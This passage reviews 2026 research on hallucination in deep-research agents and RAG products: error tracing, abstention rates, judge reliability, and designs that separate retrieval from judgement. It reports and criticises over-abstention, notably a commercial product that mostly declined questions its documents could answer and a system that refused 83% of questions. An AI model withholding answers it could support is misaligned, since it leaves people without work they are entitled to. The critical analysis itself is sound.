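A research agent may run dozens of searches before it writes a report, so an error in the report could have begun much earlier. DeepHalluBench, which Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, traces errors through the agent's visible plans, searches and summaries:

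1. It splits the run into planned actions and claims, and splits the user's request into separate requirements.
2. It checks each claim in the report against the documents cited for it. If they don't support the claim, it checks everything else the agent retrieved. Support elsewhere means the agent cited the wrong source, and no support anywhere means it fabricated the claim. It checks interim claims against everything retrieved and against earlier supported claims.
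3. It checks whether each planned action fits the request and whether it builds on an earlier hallucinated claim.
4. It links later errors to the earlier ones they appear to follow from, and so works back to the first error in each chain.

Across six agents, 9.8–15.1% of claims were fabricated and 7.5–21.4% cited the wrong source. In the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2–1.8% of planned actions were based on an earlier hallucinated claim. The share of runs affected would be higher, since a run contains many actions.

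When errors did spread, they often started early. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. This is less striking than it sounds, because an early error has more time to spread. If two linked errors fell at random points in a run, the earlier one would be in the first third about 56% of the time:

1 − (2/3)² ≈ 0.56

The links don't prove that one error caused another. The method can link two claims when one follows logically from the other, so an agent that misread the same document twice could appear to have spread an error.

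Zhan and colleagues also found that agents tended to overlook evidence that appeared in few passages. The researchers grouped similar passages and looked at the quarter of groups most relevant to the request. The agents left 83.6% of the small groups unused, compared with 74.4% of the large ones. But a group counted as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, so large groups had more chances to be counted. Missing rare evidence could be a serious problem in a compliance check, where many passages may repeat a rule but only one states the exemption.

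None of these rates measures how often hallucination occurs in ordinary use. The researchers chose 75 of the benchmark's 100 questions because they made two other agents hallucinate most, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

### Search failures in business tasks

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, collected 94 tasks from seven companies and tested 14 combinations of a model and an agent product. Eleven of the tasks asked for research on current technology. The researchers sorted the failures on these tasks by cause, with rough shares:

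| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent found the right topic but not the specific papers it needed | 35% |
| The search failed and the model used outdated facts from training | 30% |
| The agent gave up or didn't vary its searches | 15% |
| The model mixed up details from different results | 10% |
| The agent missed negative events, such as company failures | 10% |

Several of these causes lead mainly to omissions. The clearest hallucinations come from outdated facts and mixed-up details. For example, when asked about a company's latest funding round, Claude Opus 4.6 described an earlier one and gave a valuation of about $3 billion instead of $8 billion, without warning that the figures might be old.

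In one case, the same model found the right paper but credited it to the wrong institutions, which probably came from another paper in the results. It also reported the accuracy on a single test (43.3%) instead of the paper's average (62.1%). Reading each paper in a separate call might prevent the first error, because details from other papers wouldn't be in the context. It wouldn't prevent the second if both figures came from the same paper.

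When agents copied figures from several documents into one table, they also sometimes read the numbers correctly but assigned them to the wrong company. This affected about 5% of figures in tasks with fewer than 20 data points and about 25% in tasks with more than 100. In longer financial reports, one section might put a market's size at $50 billion and another at $80 billion. When documents disagreed, the models didn't consistently rely on a regulatory filing over a press release.

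In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in Claude Code but 53.5 in Codex, so the design of the software around the model clearly matters. But the gap doesn't show whether separating search from judgement would help, because the two products differ in many ways, including their prompts and tools, and the scores measure overall task quality.

### Commercial systems that decline to answer

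Commercial RAG products differ more in how often they answer than in how often their answers are right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three products by giving them the same 1,000 documents and asking each product 1,000 factual questions three times. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so a system that relied only on its documents should have declined to answer those. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They disclose this and have published their records.

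| Product | Accuracy when it answered | Declined to answer | Answered when the documents had no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Google Gemini | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The last column is based on only 18 questions, which is enough to separate Gemini from the other two but not to rank OpenAI against CustomGPT.ai.

A high abstention rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. CustomGPT.ai declined to answer about 334 times, and in 289 of those cases the documents contained the answer. In 258 of those 289, its reply had no citations. According to do Rosario and colleagues, this means the search had found nothing, but a product might also leave out citations whenever it declines. If they are right, much of the abstention was a sensible response to a poor search.

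The overall score gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only if the system is more than 80% likely to be right. OpenAI came first with an average of 0.86, followed by Gemini with 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai with 0.77, although the gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could be due to chance.

They also deducted 4 points for any answer to the 18 questions, even a right one. Gemini answered these questions 53 times and was right 33 times, presumably from its training. Without this deduction, its score would be about 0.85, close to OpenAI's 0.87. Most of the gap between the two therefore depends on whether a true but unsupported answer counts as a hallucination.

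The products also used different models, search systems and instructions. OpenAI and Gemini received an explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai didn't. The comparison therefore can't show which part of a product's design made it more likely to decline.

### When the automatic judge is wrong

Nearly all of these audits use a language model to decide what counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues compared their model's judgments with those of two people on about 120 claims. The model agreed with the people's consensus on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

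Even a much more accurate judge could distort the share of answers that contain a hallucination. In the legal audit, GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per GDPR answer. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 1% of good claims, and these mistakes are independent. It would then flag a perfect answer about 17% of the time:

1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.17

The measured rate was 20.1%. A small change in the checker could change that rate a lot, though this doesn't show that most of the flagged hallucinations were false alarms. Rates per claim are less sensitive to such changes.

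A judge can also make a consistent error that favours one design over another. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this in an experiment where three agents planned a trip and one agent's instructions named the wrong city. When the agents received each other's messages, the hallucination score rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which made it look as if the error had spread.

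But the original judge flagged any statement that didn't fit the facts. If an agent wrote that the booking record said Lisbon but the task said Barcelona, the judge counted a hallucination, even though the agent had correctly reported a problem. Rodrigues had three other models relabel 1,832 saved outputs and separate what an agent asserted from what it attributed to another source. The change in the score then splits into two parts:

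change in all mentions = change in assertions + change in reports

0.200 ≈ −0.021 + 0.220

The first part is too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all of the increase came from agents reporting the error. Of 50 outputs by the other two agents, none asserted the wrong city and 49 attributed it to someone else. Rodrigues had claimed, based on a previous version of the experiment, that sharing messages contaminated the other agents, but later withdrew the claim.

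The corrected result is also uncertain because it includes only ten trials with shared messages, and no person has yet checked the new labels. When the agents ran on a different model, 2 of 40 outputs did assert the wrong city. In later trials with two judges, sharing messages appeared to lower the rate of false assertions if both judges had to agree, but to raise it slightly if one was enough.

The same mistake could bias a test of merged and split systems. Suppose the search stage wrongly notes that firms must keep records for two years, when the regulation requires five. A judge that shares the search stage's context might mention the two-year figure while correcting it. A judge with a fresh context that received only the regulation would have no reason to mention it. A scorer that flags every false value would count a hallucination against the shared-context judge, even though both judges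 reached the right verdict.

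## Designs that keep retrieval and judgement apart

Some developers have built systems that judge evidence in a separate step from retrieval. In *OpenNovelty*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe one that checks the novelty of research papers and comes close to a full split pipeline. They have run it on more than 500 conference submissions but haven't yet measured how often its verdicts are right. Designs with better test results each cover only some of the stages.

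### The stages of a split pipeline

A full pipeline for comparing documents would have seven stages:

| Stage | Passes on | Withholds | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write queries | Neutral search terms | Any expected verdict | The terms are too narrow | Rephrased queries find different documents |
| Retrieve broadly | Every plausible document | Match scores | The search misses the key document | A document known to be relevant doesn't come up |
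| Filter for relevance and sufficiency | Relevant documents and a note of any gaps | Distractors | It drops an exemption | A sample of the rejected documents contains useful ones |
| Copy quotations | Exact passages, with dates and definitions | The searcher's opinions | It invents a passage or cuts one short | A string search fails, or the source has a condition that the quotation lacks |
| Compare one pair | A fixed label and its quotation | Other pairs and their labels | It mistakes a shared topic for a match | Repeated checks disagree |
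| Combine the labels | One verdict and the labels behind it | Free-written summaries | One wrong label decides the verdict | Changing one label reverses the verdict |
| Verify or abstain | A supported verdict or "cannot tell" | Unsupported verdicts | It repeats an earlier error or rejects a right answer | Test cases with known answers come out wrong |

### Asking for facts instead of a verdict

If a company searches for "rules that allow deletion after two years", the query contains the answer the company hopes for, and the search will favour passages that sound similar. A query for "retention period for transaction records" avoids this by naming only the topic. OpenNovelty's queries likewise describe the topic of a paper's claimed contribution and leave out the question of whether it is new. The system writes each query in three ways because different fields use different words for the same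 idea.

In *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge*, Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to request facts without supplying them. It learned to imitate plans that GPT-5.2 wrote for 1,596 questions. Each plan listed which facts to look up and how to combine them, but left out the facts themselves. For a question about how long Elon Musk has been chief executive of X Corp., the first step in the example plan is to look up who the chief executive is, which checks the question's premise. Separate calls then extract a short answer from each set of search results, and a final call answers the question from those short answers alone.

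On 111 very hard search questions, this system got 10.8% right with its trained planner and 6.3% with a planner that had instructions but no training. The same model without search got 1.8%. The trained planner was also faster, at 27.8 seconds per question compared with 41.1. But its gain over the untrained planner is only five questions, which could be chance. Kietkajornrit and colleagues measured accuracy, not hallucination. Every version with search also kept the stages separate, so the experiment tests the planning, not the effect of separating the stages.

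### Narrowing the results

The search should be broad, because later stages can't recover a document the search missed. In one example from Zhang, Tan and colleagues, OpenNovelty retrieved 2,328 results and narrowed them to 73 papers. Much of the narrowing came from fixed limits. The search engine rated 336 of the results for the three claimed contributions of the paper being assessed as perfect matches, but the system kept only ten per contribution. If the decisive paper ranked eleventh for a contribution, the judge would never receive it. When OpenNovelty reports that it can't refute a claim, it means only that it found no refutation in the papers it compared.

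A relevance filter also doesn't show whether the remaining documents are enough to decide the question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades each document for relevance. If no document passes, the system moves from trusted databases to a general web search, and if that fails too, it declines to answer. It did better than a baseline without retrieval on all five benchmarks, but that comparison is better evidence for searching than for separating the stages. The system also kept accepting false premises, perhaps because documents on the right topic pass a relevance check even when they don't support the premise. Haque and colleagues suggest checking whether a question is answerable before searching.

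### Checking quotations

The next stage copies the relevant passages, and a program can then use string matching to check that each one appears in its source. This catches invented evidence of the kind Command R produced in the ALR² experiments, but the hard part is deciding what counts as a match.

A program that checks quotations against their source will reject genuine ones if it requires too strict a match. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a test in which models listed parents' concerns, each with a quotation from the interview. When spacing was ignored, 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations appeared in the transcript, but only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's and 40.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's did. Ignoring punctuation as well raised both lower figures to 59.4%. Many of the remaining mismatches may be harmless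 rewording, because the instructions asked for concerns drawn from the parents' own words but didn't require exact copies. The test covered only ten interviews.

Legal quotations often leave out text on purpose. *GRACE* (2026) built a set of questions about Canadian law using a model that often joined the opening of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied. A plain string search would have rejected these valid quotations. The project therefore sorted quotations into six levels, from identical text to unsupported text. The levels in between included text that matched once formatting was removed and separate fragments that all appeared in the source. The project removed questions with quotations in the lowest two levels, where at least one fragment was missing from the source.

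A check that accepts separate fragments can approve a false quotation. Suppose a regulation reads "Firms must keep transaction records for five years and visitor logs for two years." A model could quote it as "Firms must keep transaction records … for two years." Both fragments are in the source, but the quotation is false. OpenNovelty's check has a similar weakness. It accepts approximate matches that score above 0.6, so a long quotation with one wrong number would probably pass. A compliance system should require numbers, dates and words such as "not" and "unless" to match exactly, and should show the judge any text that the quotation skips.

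A real quotation can still be irrelevant. Verma replaced the cited pages in legal documents with other pages from the same case and asked models to spot the bad citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of them and GPT-5.4 caught 48.5%. The models tended to accept a page about the same dispute without checking that it made the specific point. Adding grounding to the check raised detection to 51.5% and 66.3%, but it also raised false alarms from 4.1% to 5.1% for Opus 4.6 and from 15.6% to 22.6% for GPT-5.4. Most of the altered citations included a word-for-word quotation, so a program that searched the cited page for the quotation could have caught many that the models missed.

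### Comparing one pair at a time

OpenNovelty compares the submitted paper with each earlier paper in a separate call, so that one comparison can't influence another. For each claimed contribution, the model must choose one of three labels: the earlier paper can refute the claim, it can't, or the relationship is unclear. To choose the first label, the model has to quote both papers.

Each OpenNovelty call contains the full text of both papers in a pair, and the model finds and judges the passages in the same response. OpenNovelty therefore handles each pair separately but still merges retrieval and judgement within it, much like the feature calls in the patent experiment by Knappich and colleagues. In a stricter design, one call would copy the passages, a program would check them, and a fresh call would compare only those passages with the claim. The fresh call would also need any definitions,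 dates and exemptions that affect the meaning.

If a quotation fails the check, OpenNovelty changes "can refute" to "cannot refute". Zhang, Tan and colleagues chose this because wrongly calling a paper unoriginal harms its authors more than missing an overlap. But papers that really are different also get the label "cannot refute", so readers can't tell from the label whether a quotation failed the check. In a compliance check, where a missed conflict could be serious, a failed quotation should lead to "cannot tell".

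### Combining the labels

Suppose an inventor wants to know whether a bicycle lamp is new. It has three features: it charges from the wheel, brightens when the rider brakes, and sends its position to a phone. Checking three features against five papers takes 15 comparisons, each labelled "same", "different" or "cannot tell". A simple program can combine the labels:

- If one paper has "same" for all three features, the lamp is not new.
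- If every paper has at least one "different", the lamp is new compared with these five papers.
- In any other case, the verdict is "cannot tell".

Now suppose that none of the papers describes any of the features, and that each comparison has an independent 2% chance of wrongly returning "same". The chance of at least one false match is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

If a second, independent check catches 80% of the false matches, the error rate per comparison falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one false match becomes:

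1 − 0.996¹⁵ ≈ 6%

The effect of a false match on the verdict depends on the rule. In this case, the lamp would look old only if there were three false matches against the same paper, which is extremely unlikely. But if each paper described two of the features, a single false match on the third would be enough, and the chance of a wrong verdict before the second check would be 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%. In a contradiction search, one false conflict is always enough to make a consistent policy look inconsistent, so the chance of a wrong verdict over 15 comparisons would be the full 26%.

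The second check can also reject true matches. If it wrongly rejects 10% of them, a paper that describes all three features keeps all three matches only 73% of the time (0.9³). The program should therefore change a rejected match to "cannot tell" rather than "different", so that it abstains instead of falsely reporting that the lamp is new.

A fixed rule lets anyone trace a wrong verdict to a particular label. It also doesn't use the written summaries that seemed to bias the final verdict in the patent experiment. But it can't correct an obviously mistaken label, and that experiment suggested that small errors can compound over many features.

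### Why a second check is seldom independent

The 6% figure is optimistic, because two checkers tend to make mistakes on the same claims. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured this overlap in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. In their pipeline, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims and checked each claim against five passages from European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote any claims that the checker refuted. They ran the pipeline three times with each of four search set-ups, producing 1,920 final answers.

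They also audited all 606 claims that the checker refuted in its first pass. Only 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. In another 235 cases, the claim agreed with the guidelines and the checker was wrong. The remaining claims followed another source or a different version of the guidelines.

GPT-5.4 then judged the same claims as a second checker, with the same prompt and passages. It refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the first checker had wrongly refuted, or 48%, but only 3.7% of a sample of claims that the first checker had accepted. If the two checkers' mistakes had been independent, these rates should have been similar. Some of the 113 may be errors in the audit, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

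In the bicycle example, a second check that caught only 52% of false matches would leave a 13% chance of at least one false match, instead of 6%. Requiring both cardiology checkers to agree would have raised the share of refuted claims that were real hallucinations from 47% to 61%, but would have missed 50 of the 284 real hallucinations.

Checks are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different methods or evidence. When the cardiology checker refuted a claim under all four search set-ups, the claim was a real hallucination 56% of the time, compared with 26% when it refuted the claim under only one. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a checker that compared numbers and the strength of recommendations would have caught four of the five errors an expert found among accepted claims. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that uses a model trained specifically to check whether passages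 support a statement, and discards any statement that fails. The original answer still comes from a merged step.

### When corrections introduce errors

A false alarm does more harm if the system acts on it. In the cardiology pipeline, some correct claims became wrong when GPT-5.4 rewrote them to pass the checker. The checker still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 49 were genuine errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of those errors. A safer design would send disputed claims to a person or remove them, instead of having the model fix a problem that may not exist.

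Masimov and colleagues report that the pipeline reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold, but they compare 284 claims at the start with 32 answers at the end. If claims are counted both times, the number fell from 284 to 49, a nearly sixfold reduction.

The count also leaves out errors that the checker accepted. The expert reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 (range 95 to 963). This estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that the checker may have missed more errors than the 284 it found. The study did not test a merged version, so it shows how a checking stage fails but not whether splitting helped.

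### One agent per document

Some designs give each document its own model call and then let the calls respond to one another. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, MADAM-RAG. Each call, or agent, first answers the question from a single document. Another call, the aggregator, combines the answers and explains its reasoning. The agents then receive this explanation and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

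The table compares MADAM-RAG with putting all the documents in one prompt. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones. FaithEval tests how models handle false information, AmbigDocs tests questions with several valid answers, and RAMDocs combines both with irrelevant documents. Each cell gives the accuracy with one prompt, then with MADAM-RAG.

| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
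|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG did better in all nine comparisons, which is some of the best evidence for separating documents. But on RAMDocs, the most realistic test, the gain for Llama is only nine of 500 questions. With five or six documents per question, three rounds take up to about 20 model calls instead of one. Wang and colleagues didn't give the single prompt a similar amount of computation, so part of the gain may come from the extra calls.

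The debate accounts for less of the improvement than the separate reading does. On FaithEval, Llama scored 37.8% after one round with the aggregator and 43.1% after three. From the second round, every agent also receives the aggregator's proposed answer, so no agent has a fresh context any more. That could encourage the kind of over-trust that Brown and colleagues found when judges received a suggested verdict.

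Separate agents may be particularly useful for rare evidence. When one valid answer had a single supporting document and another had up to three, accuracy fell as the imbalance grew, but it fell less with MADAM-RAG than with the single prompt. The same might hold for an exemption in a compliance check, although an agent given only the exemption may be unable to identify which rule it modifies.

### Drafting from memory and from documents

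*Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GuarantRAG, a system that separates what a model remembers from what it reads. The model first writes an answer from memory. A second copy, trained to prefer the documents over remembered answers, writes another answer from the retrieved text. The system splits this second answer into individual facts and combines the two drafts as it writes the final answer.

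To do this, it finds the fact most relevant to the sentence in progress and adds it to the model's internal state before choosing the next token:

new state = current state + γ × vector for the most relevant fact

The number γ controls how strongly the fact influences the answer. In the bicycle example, the draft from memory might provide the sentence about how the lamp gets its power, and a retrieved fact might change "battery" to "wheel".

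With Qwen3-14B in reasoning mode, the hallucination rate fell from 34.7% with standard RAG to 18.4%, and average answer quality rose by about 12 points. Some of this improvement came from training. On HotpotQA, standard RAG got 34.5% of answers exactly right. Training alone raised this to 38.2%, fusion alone to 37.1%, and both together to 40.7%.

GuarantRAG doesn't separate the documents from one another, and its memory draft is in effect a judgement made before it has any evidence. That may be harmless for a factual question, where the system can replace a wrong date. In a compliance check, a draft judgement that the policy complies could still shape the final answer after the system inserts the right retention period. Zhao and colleagues didn't test such comparisons.

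In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) split the work more conventionally, among a planner, an evidence selector and an answer writer. They trained all three with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for signs of hallucination in the answer writer's internal activity. With Qwen3-8B, 21.2% of their system's answers contained a claim that the evidence didn't support, compared with 51.3% for plain RAG.

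The best earlier multi-agent system, trained to give correct answers but without this penalty, hallucinated in 32.0% of its answers. The training objective may therefore matter as much as separating the stages. Plain RAG also had no comparable reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much of the drop from 51.3% came from the separation.

### Fewer hallucinations but fewer answers

A system can nearly always reduce hallucination by answering less often. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) describes a cautious system for answering questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses. The system writes one answer with retrieved text and one without, and asks the model whether they agree. A verification step then checks the answer and gives it a confidence score. If the answers disagree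 or the score is too low, the system replies "I don't know".

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 27.9% | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| Full system | 14.4% | 2.9% | 82.7% |
| Without verification | 4.8% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Without verification or agreement check | 3.8% | 1.0% | 95.2% |

Hallucination fell from 62.5% to 2.9% mostly because the system abstained. It abstained even more without the two checks, so the checks mainly let more answers through. The percentages fit a test of 104 questions, in which plain RAG gave 29 right answers and 65 wrong ones, while the full system gave 15 right and 3 wrong. The full system therefore gave 14 fewer right answers and 62 fewer wrong ones.

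Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Plain RAG then scores 29 − 65c and the full system scores 15 − 3c. The full system scores higher if c is more than about 0.23, so it is better even when a wrong answer is a fairly minor problem. If c is more than 5, both scores are negative, and a company would do better to use neither.

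Abstaining also costs money if a person has to do the work instead. A company that sends 83% of its policy checks to a lawyer may save little, even if the remaining verdicts are reliable. Any report of a lower hallucination rate should therefore include how often the system answered and how many correct answers it lost by abstaining.

### Cost, delay and lost context

The number of tokens that splitting adds depends on how often the system reads the same text. Suppose the description of the bicycle lamp is 500 tokens long and each of the five papers is 10,000. A single merged call uses 50,500 input tokens. If each of the 15 comparisons includes the full paper, the total is 157,500, about three times as many. The system could instead read each paper once, alongside the description, to copy quotations. If each comparison then contains only the description and 500 tokens of quotations, the total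 is 67,500, about a third more than the merged call.

The time and money these designs require are often modest. GuarantRAG cost about 1.3 times as much as standard RAG and took 4.23 seconds per question instead of 3.18. But it needs access to the model's internal state, which closed models don't provide, and Zhao and colleagues report that their workaround for such models is slower and less accurate. The cardiology pipeline cost less than two cents per answer, not counting the time people spent on the audit.

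The system can compare different pairs at the same time, but each stage has to wait for the one before it. If copying, comparing and verifying are separate stages, the total delay is at least the sum of the slowest call in each. That may not matter for an overnight check of company policies, but Chen and colleagues had to answer within ten seconds.

Lost context is harder to measure than time or money, because the judge may not detect what the quotations leave out. One precaution is to give the judge the headings, definitions and cross-references around each quotation, though this lengthens the context and may bring back some distractors.

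### When a merged step is the better choice

Better instructions can sometimes achieve as much as more stages. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, compared several systems on 469 questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer. A multi-step agent with written clinical rules agreed with experts 80.1% of the time. A simpler system that searched repeatedly agreed 75.7% of the time, and one given the full records in a single context agreed 75.8% of the time. When the repeated-search system received the same rules as the agent, its agreement rose to 79.0%, which was not significantly different from the agent's.

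The agent had a clear advantage only on the longest records, where it scored 10.3 points higher than the simpler system with the rules. That result comes from ten patients. The study also didn't isolate the effect of fresh contexts, since the agent also differed from the simpler system in planning, tools and memory.

A merged step therefore makes sense when the documents are short, the model is strong, and clear instructions already give good results. It may also be the only workable choice when the verdict depends on connections between passages, as with the Egyptian seal in the Wikipedia search. If a lawyer will read every rule anyway, a fast merged system may be more useful than a slower one that often abstains.

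The best choice can also depend on the model. Moll and colleagues tested five models. With one, Gemma 4 31B, the simpler search system without the rules scored slightly higher than the agent (82.4% against 81.6%). A company that runs the four-arm test on its own documents should repeat it whenever it changes models.
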